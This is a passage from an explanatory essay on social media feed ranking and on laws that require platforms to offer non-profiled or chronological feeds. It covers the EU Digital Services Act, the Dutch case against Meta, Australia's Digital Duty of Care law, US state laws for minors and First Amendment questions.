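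None of this helps the targets of abuse. If a thousand users choose a feed full of contempt for immigrants, an immigrant who filters it out still has to live among those users.

### Platforms that keep outsiders out

Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds and filters, but the largest platforms mostly don't. In early 2023 Twitter banned outside apps that competed with its own and announced that it would end developers' free access to its data. A browser extension can get around such limits by changing the page after it loads. But it can't change a phone app, where many people scroll their feeds, and a redesign of the site can break it.

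Companies also use their terms of service against outside tools. Louis Barclay developed a browser extension called Unfollow Everything, which unfollowed all of a user's friends, groups and pages at once. This left the feed almost empty without ending any friendships. In 2021 Facebook threatened Barclay with legal action and banned him from its platforms, and he took the extension down.

Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to release a new version and use it to study how an empty feed affects people. In May 2024 he sued Meta before building it, hoping for a ruling that the company couldn't punish him. His lawyers relied on a little-used part of Section 230, the American law best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post. That part protects those who give people the technical means to restrict access to material they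 find objectionable. Zuckerman argued that this covers a tool for emptying one's own feed.

The judge dismissed *Zuckerman v. Meta* in November 2024 without deciding that question. The tool didn't exist yet, so the court couldn't assess what it would do. Zuckerman could sue again once he had built it. A developer in his position would have to build the tool and then risk a lawsuit, which a university or a company might accept but a hobbyist probably wouldn't. Even a win might not protect every kind of middleware, because the law's wording refers to restricting access to material. That fits a filter that hides insults much better than a ranker that moves local news to the top.

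## Laws that require a choice of feed

A platform can block an outside developer's tool, but it has to obey the law wherever it operates. Lawmakers have tried to give users more say over their feeds by imposing four kinds of duty on platforms. Suppose Leila, who is 17, installs a video app. The table shows what her first day would be like if each duty were the only one in force.

| The company must | Leila's first day | Where lawmakers have tried it |
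|---|---|---|
| Explain its ranking | The app opens on a personalised feed. The terms of service describe how it works, if she reads them. | European Union |
| Offer a feed without profiling | The app opens on the personalised feed. A menu contains an alternative, if she looks for it. | European Union, for the largest platforms |
| Make the alternative the default | The app opens on the alternative, and someone has to switch personalisation on. | New York and California, for minors |
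| Ask her to choose | A screen describes both feeds before she sees either. | Australia, for people over 16 |

If a law only requires the company to explain its feed or offer another one, Leila's day will probably be the same as it would have been without the law.

The company also needs videos to fill the alternative feed. Leila follows nobody yet, so a feed of followed accounts would be blank. The company could instead show her the most popular videos in her country, which requires no data about her. Those are the videos that other people engaged with most, so a feed can still rank by engagement without profiling the user.

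### Europe's right to a feed without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Article 27 covers all online platforms except those run by small companies. Platforms must explain in their terms, in plain language, which criteria matter most in choosing what a user sees and why some matter more than others. A platform that offers several ways of ordering posts must let users switch between them at any time, using a control that is easy to reach from the feed. X has published its weights, which Article 27 doesn't require.

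Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each of their recommender systems, at least one option that doesn't use profiling. EU law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their interests. TikTok's alternative to its main feed shows videos that are popular locally and around the world, while Meta's shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

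Neither article requires companies to tell users that the alternative exists, as The Next Web's *Australia will make platforms prompt users to switch off algorithmic feeds* points out. In the Ukrainian report *Австралія запровадила нові правила вибору користувачів для алгоритмів соціальних мереж*, Сизов (2026) writes that European regulators have complained that platforms don't make opting out easy enough.

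The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom took that complaint to court in 2025. Facebook and Instagram both had a feed without profiling, but users had trouble finding it, and the apps went back to the personalised feed when people reopened them.

On 2 October 2025 a judge in Amsterdam ruled that a choice that doesn't last undermines the control the Act is meant to give users. The judge gave Meta two weeks to make the option easy for Dutch users to reach and to keep their choice in place when they move around the app or restart it, or pay €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million. Meta took in about €5 million every 20 minutes in 2024, so the precedent mattered more than the money. Meta said it would appeal, arguing that the European Commission should handle such cases, not national courts.

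The judge decided the case in summary proceedings, so the ruling was provisional, and the order covered only the Netherlands. But under the judge's reasoning, users who have a right to choose a feed option also have a right to keep it.

The Commission has concentrated on the personalised feeds themselves. In January 2026 it extended an investigation of X to cover the risks of its recommender, including the switch to a Grok-based system. In February it reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design broke the Act because endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and a highly personalised recommender encourage compulsive use. TikTok can contest this preliminary finding, but it suggests that offering an alternative may not be enough if the main feed is harmful.

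A further law, the Digital Fairness Act, is meant to deal with addictive design and manipulative interfaces. The Commission had scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, which usually takes years.

### Australia's "My Feed, My Way"

Australia plans to require platforms to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), a press release of 8 September. One option includes personalised recommendations, and the other shows the friends and creators a person follows. The plan is for people over 16, because Australia has banned younger children from holding accounts on the largest platforms since December 2025, as Michigan Public's *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026) notes.

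Many news reports called this a right to opt out of algorithms. The press release is less clear, because it describes users opting in to or out of one feed on the same screen. People who do nothing would keep the ranked feed under an opt-out rule, but would see posts from the accounts they follow under an opt-in rule. A screen that nobody can skip would make new users like Leila choose, but millions of existing users will get a notice, and many will ignore it.

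The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* would let the minister require particular services to provide particular "user empowerment tools", which give users control over design features such as recommendations. The draft's provisions on feeds contain no opt-in or opt-out rule. The minister would impose the requirement by legislative instrument, a set of detailed rules made under an Act. A company that failed to provide a required tool would breach its duty of care and could face the maximum penalty, then A$109.2 million. The draft obliges the minister to seek the online safety regulator's advice before making several other kinds of rule, but not before making rules on user tools.

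The draft's definition of a "recommender feature" is also broad. It covers any service that can select material using information associated with a user's account and then display it. The list of accounts Leila follows is such information, so under a literal reading, a plain chronological feed of those accounts would count as a recommender. The rules will need a narrower definition to distinguish the two feeds.

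Parliament passed the bill on 25 November 2026, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). To win the Greens' support, the government agreed to raise the maximum penalty to the greater of A$109.2 million and 5% of worldwide turnover, so a company with A$200 billion in turnover could owe up to A$10 billion. The deal also gave people a right to sue platforms for harm, as Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports.

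The vote on Australia's Digital Duty of Care bill gave the minister the power to require an option to turn off algorithms. The department is consulting on which services must offer the choice and how the controls should work, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026). *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) is therefore slightly premature in saying that the bill makes the option mandatory. The wider duty of care takes effect after a 12-month transition. GeekRadar also points out that the government's description specifies which accounts supply the posts but not their order. A company could offer a feed of followed accounts and still put the most provocative posts first.

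Opposition leader Angus Taylor called the law a "blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The US ambassador, David Brat, warned that vaguely defined harms and heavy penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech. Both objections concern the duty to prevent harm. They are weak objections to the requirement to offer a choice of feed, which doesn't make companies remove anything.

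### What Australian experts made of it

Cyber Daily reports that academics largely welcomed the reforms. In Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*, the neuroscientist Mark Williams calls the feed choice a meaningful step towards restoring people's autonomy because it treats the products' design, rather than their users, as the problem.

Others thought the government had been too cautious. *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that most experts would have preferred an opt-in rule, under which the ranked feed isn't the default. The Fix Our Feeds campaign had asked for an opt-in rule, and a senator introduced a private bill of the same name as the campaign on 1 April, according to the Australian Government Solicitor (2026).

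Other critics object to the switch itself. In *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix*, Angus, Burgess and Third (2026) support the duty of care but argue that algorithms aren't inherently bad and that talk of an off switch makes the reforms sound much simpler than they are. An expert quoted by the science news service Scimex says that an all-or-nothing choice leaves out people who want a few recommendations alongside the accounts they follow, and notes that the draft ignores people's interest in controlling who sees what they post. Researchers at the ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decision-making, think turning personalisation off is a sensible start, but would also encourage open networks where the ranking is separate from the platform, much like the middleware on Bluesky.

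The economist Sinclair Davidson dismissed the choice as redundant, because most platforms already have a tab for followed accounts and the minister concedes that most people will stay with the algorithm. *Duty of choice* (First Principles Policy, 2026), a newsletter that quotes him, replies that those tabs are a crude form of choice and that users need real control over how the ranking works.

Davidson is right that the second feed is nothing new. The plan could add a prompt and a choice that lasts, and the Dutch case suggests that platforms won't always provide these unless they have to. But the critics of a binary choice have the stronger argument about what to offer. Someone who wants to see less gambling and keep everything else gains little from a switch that removes every recommendation. The draft's example of a user tool is control over the kind of content a service recommends, so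 the minister could require topic controls too. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) sees this power as the main way to address design risks for adults, because the draft's direct duties on recommender systems protect only people under 18.

### American laws for minors

US states have gone further than Australia on defaults, but only for children. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, bars platforms from giving under-18s an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term covers feeds that select or order users' posts based on information about the viewer or their device. The Act exempts posts from accounts the minor has chosen to follow, if the platform doesn't use other information about the minor to rank them. The Australian draft's definition lacks this exception.

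In New York, Leila would therefore start with a feed of posts from accounts she follows, and a parent would decide whether she could have an algorithmic feed. The state's attorney general proposed detailed rules in September 2025, including methods for checking ages. The restrictions take effect 180 days after the rules become final.

California's SB 976, signed in September 2024, has a similar restriction. Until the end of 2026, it protects only users whom a company actually knows to be minors. From 1 January 2027, companies must take reasonable steps to determine whether a user is a minor. This means checking adults' ages too, so a law for minors can reduce everyone's privacy.

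NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued to stop the California law. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to block the restriction on feeds but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own lawsuits that November.

Shortly before Australia published its draft, Meta agreed to let teenagers choose a feed without personalisation as part of a multibillion-dollar settlement with US states, according to Malwarebytes' *The push to stop algorithms controlling social media feeds has begun*. A company can agree to terms that a court might not have let a legislature impose, so the settlement does not show whether the Constitution permits laws like California's.

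### Whether ranking is speech

The First Amendment protects a newspaper's decisions about what to print and where. If a feed is like a front page, the government needs a strong justification for telling a company how to arrange it, but legislators have much more freedom if the feed is more like a machine that responds to people's behaviour.

The Supreme Court came closest to answering this in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform makes expressive choices when it applies its own standards to decide which posts to show and how to order them. But she did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave, not to content standards. Justice Amy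 Coney Barrett wrote separately that an algorithm that only shows people what it predicts they will like might deserve different treatment.

X's published code shows why the distinction is hard to apply. Most of a post's score comes from predictions about one user's behaviour, which looks like the kind of feed the Court set aside. But X chose to count a reply as ten likes, and its software also labels posts that fish for replies and puts warnings on others. X could argue that the weights are an editorial judgement about the value of conversation, and California could answer that the formula counts a reasoned reply and a furious one equally, so the weight doesn't reflect a view of either.

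The Ninth Circuit treated this as a question about how each algorithm works. NetChoice had challenged the law on behalf of its members, and the court held that it couldn't decide the question without evidence from individual companies, so three of them then sued separately. To win, they may have to describe in court exactly how their feeds choose posts.

A company that argues in court that its ranking is its own expression may also face liability for that expression in other cases. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia relied on *Moody* to hold that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech. Section 230 covers only other people's posts, so it didn't protect the company from the claim about its recommendations.

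The four duties burden speech to different degrees. A law that requires a company to offer a second feed leaves the ranked one available to anyone who wants it, which should make it easier to defend than New York's ban on ranked feeds for minors without a parent's consent. Even a duty to explain carries some legal risk in the United States. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of another California law, which required platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech, after finding that those parts probably compelled speech.

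### The case for a chronological default

Many of the Australian experts wanted more than a choice. The argument for making chronological feeds the default goes roughly like this:

1. Most people keep the feed they start with.
2. A chronological feed contains less harmful material than a ranked one.
3. People who see less of that material, or who spend less time scrolling, are better off.
4. Anyone who prefers a ranked feed can switch it on, so the default costs them little.
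5. So the law should make the chronological feed the default.

It is plausible that people tend to keep the default feed, since most people who joined the 2023 experiment on X were already using the default, the ranked feed. But X wanted them to use that feed, and people are less likely to keep a default when a company profits from getting them to leave it. Since 2010, American banks have needed a customer's consent before charging overdraft fees on everyday debit-card purchases. Banks promoted the service heavily, and many of the customers who overdrew most often signed up. A platform could similarly promote its ranked feed with a banner above every chronological feed offering "posts picked for you", and the heaviest users might be the first to accept. A law would therefore have to limit how often a company can ask users to switch.

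The claim about harmful material is the weakest part of the argument. Ranked feeds on Twitter were angrier than chronological ones, but in Meta's 2020 experiment the chronological feed had more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though far fewer uncivil ones. A chronological feed also favors accounts that post the most. A company could limit each account to three posts a day. A rule against profiling would allow that limit, but a rule requiring newest-first order might forbid it because the feed would no longer be strictly chronological.

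Chronological feeds reduce use, but whether that helps depends on what people do instead. In the 2020 experiment, people with a chronological Instagram feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. A law that covered every large platform would leave fewer ranked feeds to move to, so it could reduce total scrolling more than an experiment on one app suggests. The gain in well-being would probably be small, judging by the study in which people were paid to cut their use. Some people also don't want to use social media less.

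The evidence on political attitudes gives little reason to move existing users to a chronological feed. On X, turning the ranker on changed users' opinions but turning it off didn't, apparently in part because people kept following the accounts it had introduced. If the same is true on other platforms, a chronological default would do most for new users, because a ranker hasn't yet influenced whom they follow. But it also works worst for new users like Leila, because they follow nobody. The company would have to suggest accounts when she signs up, and those suggestions could steer her much as a ranked feed would have.

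Someone who misses the ranked feed can restore it in a few seconds, but people who post can't restore it for other users. A potter with 50 followers can reach strangers through a ranked feed, but she would reach hardly anyone new if most users stayed on a chronological default. Celebrities and established news outlets would lose much less because they already have audiences.

The case for a lasting choice of feed still holds despite these problems, because it needs only the premise that people are entitled to decide how an app chooses their posts. It applies even to people who choose the ranked feed. A chronological default, however, needs evidence that it benefits users, because it makes the choice for everyone who never thinks about it.

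Australia could collect some of that evidence. Its rules will have to assign a feed to existing users who ignore the notice. The regulator could have platforms assign those users at random, half to the ranked feed and half to a feed of the accounts they follow, with an easy way to switch. After six months, it could publish how many people in each group had switched, how much time they spent across all their apps, and which feed they said they preferred. The results would apply to the people a default affects, because the test would include only users who hadn't made a choice.
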